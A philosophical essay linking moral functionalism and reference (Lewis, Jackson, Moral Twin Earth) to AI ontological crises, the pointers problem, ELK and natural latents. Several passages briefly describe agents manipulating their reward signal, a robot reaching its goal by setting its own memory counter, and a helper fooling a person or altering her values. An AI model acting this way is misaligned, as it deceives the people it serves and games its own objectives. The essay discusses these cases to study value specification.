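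Lewis faced a milder form of this problem with colours. He admitted that nobody has an authoritative statement of our folk theory of colour and that this creates some "semantic indecision", but he was confident that the indecision stays within safe limits. That is plausible for colours, where the worst outcome is perhaps that a few shades are neither clearly blue nor clearly green. Indecision about moral words is more worrying if it extends to whether to punish an innocent person.

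### Waiting for a mature theory

Jackson and Pettit also reply that the definition should use *mature* folk morality, the theory people would accept after removing the inconsistencies in their current one and giving up attitudes that do not survive reflection. Utilitarians and their critics could then be disagreeing about what this theory will contain. Jackson and Pettit argue that people who write books on ethics must think they have some chance of convincing readers, so many of them must expect at least some agreement.

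Agreement, if it comes, will settle which sentence T is, but more than one sequence of properties could still satisfy T. The observer of the two patients and all her colleagues could accept the same theory about Good states, and that theory would still have 48 realisations. A mature theory has only one realisation only if it contains enough input clauses or the available properties are few enough.

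It is also not clear what makes a theory mature. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, points out that moral debate might end in a "bogus" consensus, so what matters is how folk morality *should* develop. (The Canberra Plan is a nickname for the method of collecting platitudes and finding what satisfies them.) Jackson appeals to critical reflection but admits that people disagree about what it involves. If "should" and "critical" are words we are trying to define, we cannot use them to choose the theory that defines them. If we already understand them, they are old words with normative content, and much of the normative content we need is in place before we write the Ramsey sentence.

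Jackson hoped for convergence but allowed that different communities might end up with different mature moralities. "Right" would then mean right for one community or another. Robinson finds this unattractive whether or not each present-day speaker already belongs to a definite future community. If they do, people from different communities mean different things by "right" when they argue now, and nobody can know which arguments are affected. If they don't, "right" is indeterminate on exactly the questions where the communities would differ, which probably include the ones people argue about today.

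Jackson and Pettit accept part of this. They concede that there may turn out to be several consistent mature theories, similar enough for people to have real disagreements on many issues but not on all. They regard this as a drawback, and argue that any theory of moral language must leave open whether two people mean the same by "right".

A critic might reply that the meaning of "impermissible" stays the same throughout a debate about killing, whichever side wins, so the clauses under debate cannot fix it. Jackson and Pettit ask what else could fix it. Intending to mean what other people mean is not enough, because we can fail to do so and because it leaves open what the others mean. They suspect that the critic is thinking of a non-natural property to which moral words connect directly. Such a property would play the same part as the relation Newman thought we must understand directly. They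 object that we have no reason to believe that anything has such properties, and that we could not explain how an English speaker and a Croatian speaker came to use their different words for the same one.

Smith's own 1994 theory also relied on convergence. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) recalls that he defined a desirable state of affairs as one that everybody would want if their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism, which requires, among other things, knowledge and a coherent set of desires. The extra content here comes from a theory of rationality. It would give "desirable" a definite referent if everyone converged, but people can have coherent desires for very different things, so Smith made convergence a further condition. He now thinks his route to this theory was a dead end, and bases his account on what it is to be an agent.

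### Moral Twin Earth

The replies so far mostly make the role more specific, by adding clauses or completing the theory. An argument by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons makes this specificity a problem. They first used it in the early 1990s against Richard Boyd, who held that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. Hambly and Yeo explain in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology* that, on Boyd's theory, our interactions with the property make our beliefs about it more accurate over time. In the original case, which Levy summarises in *Moore on Twin Earth*, a different property regulates the use of words like "right" on another planet, yet the inhabitants still seem to disagree with us about morality.

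In 2009 Horgan and Timmons directed the argument at Jackson's view. Elliott and Isserow retell it with the video game characters Sonya, from Earthrealm, and Kano, from Outworld. The folk moralities of the two worlds are much alike. In both, people use words like "good" and "right" to reason about well-being, usually act on their moral judgements, and treat them as especially important. But Sonya's folk morality is roughly consequentialist (it judges acts by their results), while Kano's gives more weight to duties. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory and Kano denies it, and each is right according to the folk morality of their own world.

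If "obligatory" refers to whatever fills its role in the speaker's folk morality, Sonya's word refers to one property and Kano's to another. Giving to charity can have the first and lack the second, so both statements can be true and they do not conflict. But most people think Sonya and Kano disagree. Horgan and Timmons also complain that on Jackson's view people on Outworld would not have our moral concepts, which seems objectionably human-centred.

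The Moral Twin Earth argument is in one respect the reverse of Newman's objection, because each role has exactly one occupant but the occupants differ. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* describes the argument as a threat to any naturalist and realist theory that gives moral words "sufficiently determinate referents". A change that helps answer one objection can therefore strengthen the other. Adding the input clause "giving to charity is obligatory" to Earth's morality and its opposite to Outworld's reduces the number of realisations on each planet, but it also makes the two words more likely to refer to different things.

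Elliott and Isserow doubt that the example is possible as Horgan and Timmons describe it. If the two roles are very similar, one property may well be the best fit for both. But if they are very different, we no longer think there is a real disagreement. Suppose people on Outworld called an act "right" only if it involved vigorous exercise, and expected "obligatory" acts to reduce fat and build muscle. We would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

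But in their main reply, they grant that the words refer to different properties and argue that people can disagree without asserting incompatible things. In one of their examples, Sonya and Kano are waiting for a match that will begin when it next rains. Kano sees clouds in the east and predicts that the match will start soon, and Sonya answers that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but given what Sonya takes Kano to believe, hers expresses disagreement with his. Similarly, Sonya's claim about charity leads her to believe that there are usually especially weighty reasons to give, apart from self-interest, while Kano's leads him to deny this. So they disagree about reasons, even if "obligatory" means different things to them.

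This reply seems to depend on "reason" meaning the same on both planets. If we also defined "reason" by its role in each planet's theory of what to do, someone could construct the same example for it. The reply may be enough to account for an argument between Sonya and Kano, but it does not give "right" a common referent, and was not meant to. Someone who wants to promote what is right, and not merely to have genuine arguments about it, still needs to know which of the two properties to promote.

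### The most natural candidate

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed in 2016 that naturalness can give both words the same referent. As in Lewis's account, what a word refers to depends on how well a property fits people's use of the word and on how natural the property is. Suppose that having the best results fits Sonya's use best, while respecting everyone's rights fits Kano's slightly better but is much less natural. Both words then refer to having the best results. If giving to charity has the best results and not giving does not, Kano is mistaken. The same rule would help with Williamson's dilemma, since it can select one of several realisations of a weak folk morality.

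The extra content in this case comes from which acts are really alike, not from either planet's theory or the speakers' judgements. It can therefore give the two planets' moral words the same referent even though their folk moralities differ, which further clauses cannot do. But this works only if one candidate referent is far more natural than the others near it. If respecting rights is as natural as having good results, each word keeps its own referent and the disagreement is again only apparent.

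It is also uncertain what makes a moral property natural. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, points out that people do not defer to scientists about what is good as they do about what is water. Keeping a promise and comforting a friend may share no property that scientists would mention. He suggests that moral words refer to *moral* kinds, which normative theory identifies. Two communities mean the same by "good" if the same moral kind regulates their use of the word, even if the things they call good belong to very different natural kinds. This account gives Sonya and Kano a common subject, and probably groups acts in a way that people care about. But anyone who uses it to define "good" must already know which groupings are morally significant.

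Robinson argues that people with wrong beliefs about water still refer to it, because the word refers to a natural kind. A clear convention can also fix a word's reference. Someone who thinks that Australian football forbids punching the ball is wrong about the game, because its rules are settled. "Marriage" has much less to keep its reference the same across societies, and Robinson sees no evidence that "right" has enough.

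Looking back in 2024, Smith is "tempted" to think that basic features of the world attract the reference of our moral words, but he does not commit to this. He thinks that agents who can know the world and satisfy their desires in it are metaphysically distinctive, and that this supports a morality of duties. If he is right about both, Kano's planet may have the better theory. A metaphysician who concluded that good results were the more natural property would side with Sonya's planet.

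Perhaps metaphysics should not settle the matter in this way. Hambly and Yeo discuss an argument that begins with Boyd's theory of reference, adds that a certain descriptive property regulates our use of "right", and concludes that acts are right if and only if they have that property. They deny that this argument can justify its conclusion. One reason is that people do not ordinarily accept that a property makes acts right until they have checked it against their moral judgements. Another is that we test a theory of reference partly by whether it agrees with those judgements, so we cannot then use it as independent support for them.

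Both reasons seem to apply to naturalness too. Suppose the most natural candidate for "right" turned out to be "satisfies the most desires", and punishing an innocent person sometimes satisfied the most desires. Few people would accept that the punishment was right merely because the property was natural. Most would ask whether it could really be right, and if they decided it couldn't, they would look for another candidate or another theory of reference.

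## Carrying a utility function from one world model to another

An agent may define its goals by roles in a predictive model and then adopt a better model that lacks those roles. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the old model, is not defined for the states of the new one. De Blanc calls an agent's model of the world its ontology, and he calls this problem an ontological crisis. *Ontology Identification* isolates the same problem by asking how one could write a program that maximises the amount of diamond, whatever it later learns about physics.

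An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. The observer of the two patients would do the same if she wanted only smiles. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal only stands in for those effects, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal.

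### Matching states by what they predict

De Blanc's own method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A contains the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models, since de Blanc treats them as fixed features of the agent's body.

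He looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. If U is the old utility function, the agent can give each new state the utility of the old state it matches. The map may also match a new state with several old ones, each with some probability. The new state then gets the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He expects the models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality.

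To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, he adds a second map from the old states to the new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. The agent can now use the old model to predict what an action will do in the new one. It translates the new state into an old one with φ, applies the old model's transition, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. This should agree with the new model's own prediction. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way, and the two should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses the pair of maps that minimises

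```
  Σx D(T1ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹ T0ˣ φ)  +  D(A1 ‖ A0 φ)
+ Σx D(T0ˣ ‖ φ T1ˣ φ⁻¹)  +  D(A0 ‖ A1 φ⁻¹)
```

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero if they are the same. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor in both sensor terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

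### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc thinks that the agent should most plausibly still go to the right end. He can just about imagine an argument for stopping one cell short, since the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer seems wrong to him. To find the maps, he used hill-climbing, which starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Different starting points led to different results, so he ran the search ten times and kept the best one:

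| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as it should. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old cells, which are recovered at least 85% of the time, but the new middle cell is recovered only 28% of the time. Simulating an action through the old model is also inaccurate. A step left from the middle cell takes the agent to cell 2, but the simulation gives cell 2 only about a 35% chance and the left end 51%. It is still clear which cell is the goal because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models.

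De Blanc keeps the best map from ten runs but has no rule for choosing between maps with the same score, and his own example contains such a tie. If we reverse both corridors and exchange "left" and "right" in the actions and the readings, we get the same two models back. Reversing his best map therefore gives another map with exactly the same score, which splits the middle cell 0.496 to 0.503 instead. That difference hardly matters, but in other cases the choice between tied maps can matter a great deal.

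### A corridor and its mirror image

A shorter corridor has three cells, L, M and R. The agent can step left or right, but it can't tell the cells apart by what it sees. Being in L is worth 1, and being in either of the other cells is worth 0. The new model has three states in a row, 1, 2 and 3, and two actions that move the agent along the row.

If we can match the two models' actions either way round, two maps qualify. One matches state 1 with L and state 3 with R. The other matches state 1 with R and state 3 with L, and swaps the two actions. Because the corridor is symmetric, the two models make the same predictions under either map. State 1 is worth 1 under the first map, and state 3 is worth 1 under the second. Averaging the two gives states 1, 2 and 3 utilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

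| What the map must preserve | Maps | Average utility of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The number of states | 6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Transitions, with either matching of the actions | 2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Transitions and the names of the actions | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Transitions and a bell heard only at L | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The last two rows assume that "left" moves the agent towards state 1 and that the new model puts the bell there.

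An agent that averaged the two maps would leave the middle and not care which end it went to. This seems reasonable if the maps are treated as equally likely hypotheses about what the agent wants. But an agent can usually test its hypotheses, and it can't test these because they agree about everything it will ever observe. It would never find out whether it had gone to the right end, and it is doubtful that there is anything to find out. Under Lewis's rule the old goal would no longer refer to anything, while under Carnap's it would refer to one end, but the agent would not know which.

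Holding the action names fixed works because the agent recognises "left" as the same action in both models. The bell works even if the agent does not recognise the sound, because it gives one cell a different reading from the other two. The corridor then no longer fits its mirror image, however we match the readings. But in de Blanc's four-cell corridor, each end has its own reading. If we could rematch both actions and readings, that corridor would fit its mirror image, and an agent that wanted to be at the right end might go to the left end.

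So de Blanc's method relies on more than structure. It also uses fixed labels for actions and sensor readings, which have the same function as observation terms in a Ramsey sentence. Without them, the agent faces a version of the permutation problem that Smith raised for colours and moral words. De Blanc leaves open what an agent should do if someone replaces its sensors or motors, since it could then no longer take these labels for granted.

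### Anything with three positions

A unique map between two models doesn't determine what either model describes. A fan with three speeds and two buttons, "slower" and "faster", has the same transitions as the corridor. If states need only match in structure, the slowest speed fits the role of L as well as the left end of the corridor does. If any function counts as a transition, we can even copy the corridor's transitions onto a teacup, the Moon and the number seven, with the teacup in the role of L.

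Requiring that the agent's own actions cause the transitions excludes the teacup, and the fan too unless the agent is pressing its buttons. But suppose the agent is a robot with a counter in its memory that tracks which cell it should be in. Stepping left lowers the counter, stepping right raises it, and the bell rings when the counter shows 1. As long as the wheels grip the floor, the counter fits the model as well as the robot's position does. If "being in L" names whatever fills the role, it might name the state in which the counter shows 1, and the robot could then reach its goal by setting the counter to 1.

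### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's pointers problem concerns the difference between the counter and the corridor. He claims that what people value depends on latent variables in their models of the world, meaning variables they infer but do not observe. People care about the real thing, not their estimate of it. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy her. But what should a helper do for her if there are no ghosts?

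This adds two difficulties to de Blanc's problem. First, the models belong to different agents. The helper has to serve a goal stated in another person's model, and it would be a mistake to match the helper's variables to that person's *beliefs*, even if her beliefs are usually accurate. Second, the person works out only small parts of her model at any time. She may want strangers to be happy without ever having estimated how happy a particular stranger is, so the helper often has no estimate to match.

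Abram Demski, commenting on Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem*, calls this the ontology mismatch problem and separates it from several others. One is how to specify values with a small amount of information that "points at" them, which is also what a role definition is supposed to do. Another is how to say what people would value if they could evaluate their options more fully than they can. A third is that behaviour doesn't reveal values. Stuart Armstrong has shown that many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't help, since it is easy to learn a person's values with the sign reversed. We can't use simplicity to choose between the corridor's two maps either. Finally, a helper that knew what people valued might still change their values to ones that are easier to satisfy. This problem could remain even if every valued concept had a unique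 referent.

Demski's main example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce each other. Both models may predict the symptoms equally well. The first has an additional variable, whether the person is depressed, which could in principle vary while everything else stays the same. Suppose people can understand only the first model and want to eliminate depression, while their helper uses the second, which lacks that variable. The helper should not just convince them that depression is gone. But if it used their model, it would lose the detailed knowledge that makes it useful.

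Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and would prefer a method that then fails gracefully to one that uses the best translation available. De Blanc's method has this weakness because it chooses the map with the best score, however bad that score is. Lewis's definitions handle this case somewhat better, since a term names nothing if nothing comes close enough to filling its role.

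A translation can also be accurate but miss a distinction that matters. Suppose the observer's old model has a single Good state that makes patients smile, and a new model divides it into contentment and the muscle spasm of tetanus. If both new states produce the same smiles and respond the same way to her actions, de Blanc's method matches both with the old Good state and gives them the same utility. She would presumably want only one, but neither model contains that preference.

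In Demski's alternative, a person who needs help can trust a helper whose model she doesn't understand if, in her own model, the helper's estimates correlate with the true value of the variable she cares about. Correlation with her own estimate isn't enough, because a helper could achieve that by fooling her. For example, she might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for work on depression more than she trusts herself to judge how depressed somebody is.

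This gives the helper a goal without requiring the two models to match, but it doesn't make the observer's concept definite if it wasn't already. In the earlier case, two natural patterns of brain activity can swap the role of "Good". A scanner whose reports track one pattern tracks Good states under one interpretation and the other states under the second. To choose between the interpretations, the observer has to assume that the scanner detects *Good* states, and her evidence from smiles doesn't force her to assume this. Demski seems willing to accept that. He thinks we decide what counts as a more accurate model of a hidden variable, since the variable may not exist objectively.

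He also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. A person who learned that there were no ghosts might keep all these values without the explanation. She might instead give up every value she had justified by ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure and beauty. Or she might keep some and drop others, perhaps by asking what she would have valued if she had never believed in ghosts. A helper could try to predict her reaction and act on it, but she may not trust her first reaction and may want to think carefully before deciding. In that case the helper can't work out what to do from her old model or her likely behaviour.

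### Anchoring the translation

*REPL's and ELK* returns to matching by structure. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.) The proposal is to learn a map F from a machine's states to a human's by making two routes agree:

```
machine state  —— machine predicts ——→  next machine state
      |                                       |
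      F                                       F
      ↓                                       ↓
 human state   ——  human predicts  ——→   next human state
```

One route lets the machine predict and then translates. The other translates first and lets the human predict. If they end in human states h₁ and h₂, the quantity to minimise is

Dist(h₁, h₂) + λ |U(h₁) − U(h₂)|

The first term is the distance between the two states, and λ sets the weight of the second. The second term gives extra weight to errors that affect what the human values. De Blanc's formula has no such term and counts every state equally.

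The proposal deliberately ignores what the states mean. It relies on the intuition that one can often see which points of two unlabelled graphs correspond. This is true of lopsided graphs, but three points in a row look the same from either end. Also requiring that both agents' observations come from the same state of the world can rule out the mirror-image map. If the human hears the bell at L whenever the machine detects it at 1, the mirror-image map makes the two routes disagree.

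The formula has another gap. Suppose the human's model contains a state that never changes, such as the robot having broken down for good. A map that sends every machine state to that one gets a perfect score, because both routes always end there. De Blanc's second map, from the old states back to the new, rules out such a map. A commenter objects that the proposal also assumes we can already identify "the state according to the AI/human", which may be one of the hard parts.

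Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a much stronger anchor. They assume that both descriptions apply to the same trajectories, which are complete histories of what happened. Each trajectory has a list of feature strengths, and a person values it by multiplying each strength by a weight and adding the results. Her feedback uses the same weights but depends on the features she *believes* are present, possibly mistakenly.

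In one of their examples, a person evaluates computer code by four features. The table shows what she believes about five blocks of code:

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block 5 contains a vulnerability, but she doesn't notice it. If she sees only blocks 2 to 5, her feedback never depends on the weight she gives to vulnerabilities, so it is consistent with her wanting them. If she also sees block 1, where she notices a vulnerability, her feedback determines that weight. She still misjudges block 5, but this does no harm as long as the helper knows what she believes about it.

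Lang and Forré also give a general formula for the remaining ambiguity. It consists of all the changes in the trajectories' values that could result from changing the weights without changing any of her feedback. The ambiguity vanishes if her beliefs about what she has seen can be combined, by adding and scaling, to give the true features of every possible trajectory.

A translation from a helper's features to hers must then give the right result for every trajectory separately. This leaves at most one linear translation for all the combinations of features that can occur. The corridor's mirror image fails, because a robot that spends a whole trajectory in state 1 either spends it in L or does not. However, somebody has to know how the person's features apply to each trajectory, and Lang and Forré admit that we have no explicit list of her features. They also point out that one model always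 works, with a single feature, "goodness", whose strength in a trajectory is how much she values that trajectory. But anyone who knew that model would already know her values, so defining "goodness" this way would not help to find them.

*Constituting What Counts* (2026) questions whether there is one right ontology for a machine to learn. It proposes a "meeting point" where the machine's picture of the world and the human's can interact, so that the machine's reasoning remains answerable to what the human cares about. Like Demski's proposal, this leaves the person some authority over what counts as a good translation. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) instead looks for conditions which guarantee that, if two agents make the same predictions, one agent's hidden variable is a function of the other's.

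## Hidden variables fixed by what they predict

De Blanc's maps are chosen to match two finished models as closely as possible. One can instead limit in advance which hidden variables a model may contain, so that agents who make the same predictions arrive at the same variables. Causal states and natural latents are both meant to do this. A causal state groups together all the histories that lead to the same forecast. A natural latent is a variable that one can read off from either of two sets of observations, and that explains all of the connection between them. These definitions rule out Newman's arbitrary copies, but they also exclude things that an agent might value.

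### Histories with the same forecast

An observer writes down 1 on each day that a patient smiles and 0 on each day that he doesn't. After some years she has a long record and wants to forecast the days ahead. She needn't remember all of it. Two histories are interchangeable for this purpose if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next:

past ~ past′  if and only if  P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

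A causal state is the set of all histories that are equivalent to a given one in this sense. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces it to methods for detecting chaos in turbulent fluids, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) still uses it to describe rows of magnetic spins. Despite the name, Shalizi and Crutchfield write in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that causality enters their theory only in an "extremely weak sense", in which one kind of event follows another with a regular probability.

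They compare causal states with every other way of sorting histories into groups. To measure how much memory a grouping needs, they use its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each group. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out which group the current history belongs to. They prove that:

1. No other grouping gives better forecasts than the causal states.
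2. Any grouping that forecasts as well needs at least as much memory.
3. If it forecasts as well and needs the same memory, it is the same grouping, except perhaps for histories that have probability zero.

The main step in the proof is that a group mixing histories from two causal states averages two different forecasts, which adds uncertainty. So a grouping that forecasts as well as the causal states can only subdivide them, which takes more memory. *What Is a Macrostate* therefore describes the causal states as the coarsest grouping that keeps all the predictive information.

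The theorems assume that one knows the exact probabilities, that these do not change over time, and that one can use only the sequence's past to predict its future. They also concern forecasts of every length. A grouping that only has to predict tomorrow may need less memory, because it can merge histories that differ only in what they imply about next week.

### A patient who never misses two days running

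Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, illustrate the definition with the golden mean process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s that never contains two 0s in a row. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a 1, and is always 1 after a 0. In the observer's records, this would describe a patient who never goes two days in a row without smiling.

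The process has two causal states. Call the patient's state A if he smiled on the last day and B if he did not:

```
A  →  smile     (probability 1/2), stay in A
A  →  no smile  (probability 1/2), go to B
B  →  smile     (probability 1),   go to A
```

He enters B only from A, and only half the time, so B is half as probable as A. Their probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. Here is how the causal states compare with remembering less or more:

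| What the observer remembers | Probabilities of the groups | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next day (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.918 |
| The last day | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| The last two days | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.667 |

Remembering two days separates "smiled on both" from "smiled only on the second", but both groups get the same forecast. The extra memory doesn't improve the forecast, and merging the two groups gives A.

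The observer's earlier theory left her with dozens of candidates for her hidden states. Here the theorems identify the states uniquely, but they don't determine which one she should want the patient to be in. If she decides that the Good state is the one that most reliably predicts a smile, she has chosen B. The patient is in B only after a day without a smile, so to keep him there more often she would have to make him smile less. If she chooses A, being in the Good state is just having smiled on the last day.

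The exception for histories of probability zero matters more to her than to a physicist. In this process, two consecutive days without a smile have probability zero, so she can assign such a history to either state without affecting any forecast. If it happened, she would have to revise her model. Until then, her definition doesn't settle whether a patient who went two days without smiling would be in a Good state, although she may well care about the answer.

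### The sequence 0101

Barnett and Crutchfield's Period-2 process repeats 01 forever and is equally likely to start with either symbol. It has two causal states, one for histories that end in 0 and one for histories that end in 1. The forecasts are certain, and because each state has probability 1/2, making them requires exactly one bit of memory.

As long as "0" and "1" keep their meanings, a single observation is enough to tell the two states apart. If we replace the symbols with variables, as in a Ramsey sentence without observation terms, we are left with two symbols, x and y, each always followed by the other. Swapping x and y doesn't change this description, so it can't distinguish a state that means the patient is about to smile from one that means he is about to stop. Similarly, de Blanc's agent could not distinguish the two ends of a symmetrical corridor once it lost the names of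 its actions.

The golden mean process doesn't have this symmetry. The next symbol is certain in only one of its states, so the observer could still tell A from B if she replaced both symbols with variables. But Newman's objection would then apply. If "1" can stand for any set of days, there is a set that never leaves out two days in a row and otherwise has the right frequencies, whatever the patient does. She therefore learns nothing about him from the claim that *some* set of days fits this pattern.

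The direction of prediction matters too. Suppose a colleague reads the same records from the latest day to the earliest and tries to work out what came before. Her causal state at any point depends on the day that follows it, while the observer's depends on the day before. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) shows that in the golden mean process these are different variables and that neither determines the other. With the probabilities used here, three combinations can occur, each with probability 1/3:

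| Day before | Day after |
|---|---|
| Smile | Smile |
| Smile | No smile |
| No smile | Smile |

If there is no smile the day after, the observer's variable must be in state A. If there is a smile, A and B are equally likely. Knowing the colleague's variable therefore leaves an average of 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the observer's, and the same holds in reverse. The two women assign the same probability to every record, and each uses the best hidden variable for her task. Yet neither can always translate the other's variable into her own.

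### What two observations share

Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can rule out such a failure. In their set-up, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to some observations, and they agree to split these into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each then explains the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, which the other may never have thought of. Wentworth and Lorell write Λ for a latent and give two conditions:

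- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either part alone. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent meets both conditions. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, one artist draws random green and purple lines. A second artist receives a copy with only the green lines and adds new purple ones. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures. Anyone can see them in either picture, and once we know them, the purple lines in one picture don't help us predict those in the other. Knowing the whole first picture also makes the two independent, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second. The position of a single green line is visible in both pictures but doesn't explain why the other green lines match.

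Their central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable, and suppose that after we learn Λ, R could still take two values, each with probability 1/2. We can compute R from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, the two computations would disagree half the time, like two separate coin tosses. But redundancy requires them always to agree. The same argument works for any other probabilities that leave R uncertain, so R must be a function of Λ.

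If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it is a function of any mediator Bob might use. If Bob's latent is also natural, each is a function of the other, so the two latents carry exactly the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he has chosen, *only* if hers is natural. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent. This is a poor explanation of the observations, but it is a mediator, because once we know X₁, observing it again adds no information about X₂. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally choose X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

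We can check the colleague's case against these conditions by taking the past as X₁ and the future as X₂. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that past and future are independent given the causal state, so the causal state is always a mediator. It is also always a function of the past. In the alternating sequence it is a function of the future too, because the next symbol reveals the last one, so there the causal state is a natural latent. In the golden mean process the future doesn't determine the causal state, which is why two people who agreed about every probability could end up with different states.

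### Two thousand flips of a coin

Real observations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow errors, which they measure in bits. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only one of the two parts.

They illustrate this with Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median of the results, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails was more common. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, since both batches usually have the same one. If she infers the first batch's median from the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain on average. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins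 whose bias is within roughly 0.03 of one half.

The approximate theorem bounds how uncertain the median can be once we know the bias. The bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell note that a more careful proof halves this bound. The actual remaining uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

The bias almost determines the median, but if we know only that heads were more common, the bias could be anywhere above one half. The median is therefore not a natural latent. The bias comes closer to being one, because each batch of 1,000 flips gives a good estimate of it.

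### Why a teacup cannot take its place

Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest that the first attempt to define a pattern mathematically may have been in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. There, two relations share a pattern if they are isomorphic. Newman attacked this notion of structure. Causal states and natural latents avoid his objection because their definitions also refer to particular observations and their probabilities.

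The observer's theory of inner states had 48 realisations because she could exchange any state for any other, as long as she changed "hosts" to match. She can't do this with a natural latent, because the observations settle its value in each case. If the latent has two values, she can call one "teacup" and the other "Moon", but she can't choose which days are teacup days. Newman's copies only had to have the right number of members, whereas a copy of a natural latent also has to change whenever the observations change the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call any two natural latents "isomorphic" in a stronger sense than Russell's, meaning that whenever Alice's latent has a certain value, Bob's has the matching one.

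A causal state is fixed in a similar way, since it is a function of the history. But Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems compare it only with other functions of the history, so they don't rule out something that left no trace in the record, such as the patient's private opinion of the observer. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that without requiring minimality, one could add internal states without limit and still generate the same sequence.

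So both methods use explicit definitions, as the observer did when she defined a Good state as one that a smiling patient is in. Ramsey's complaint about such definitions partly applies. If the observer begins to record sleep as well as smiles, her histories contain more detail, and her causal states may change. But unlike Ramsey's man with three places, she doesn't have to invent a new definition each time, because the same rule produces the new states.

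The definitions also fix only a variable, not the thing in the world that carries it. Suppose a pattern of brain activity and a hormone level always rise and fall together, and the latent is a function of either. The observer can't tell from the definition whether she cares about the brain activity or the hormone. This gap is much smaller than Newman's, since both candidates are connected with the smiles, but it may still matter if someone later finds a drug that changes one without the other.

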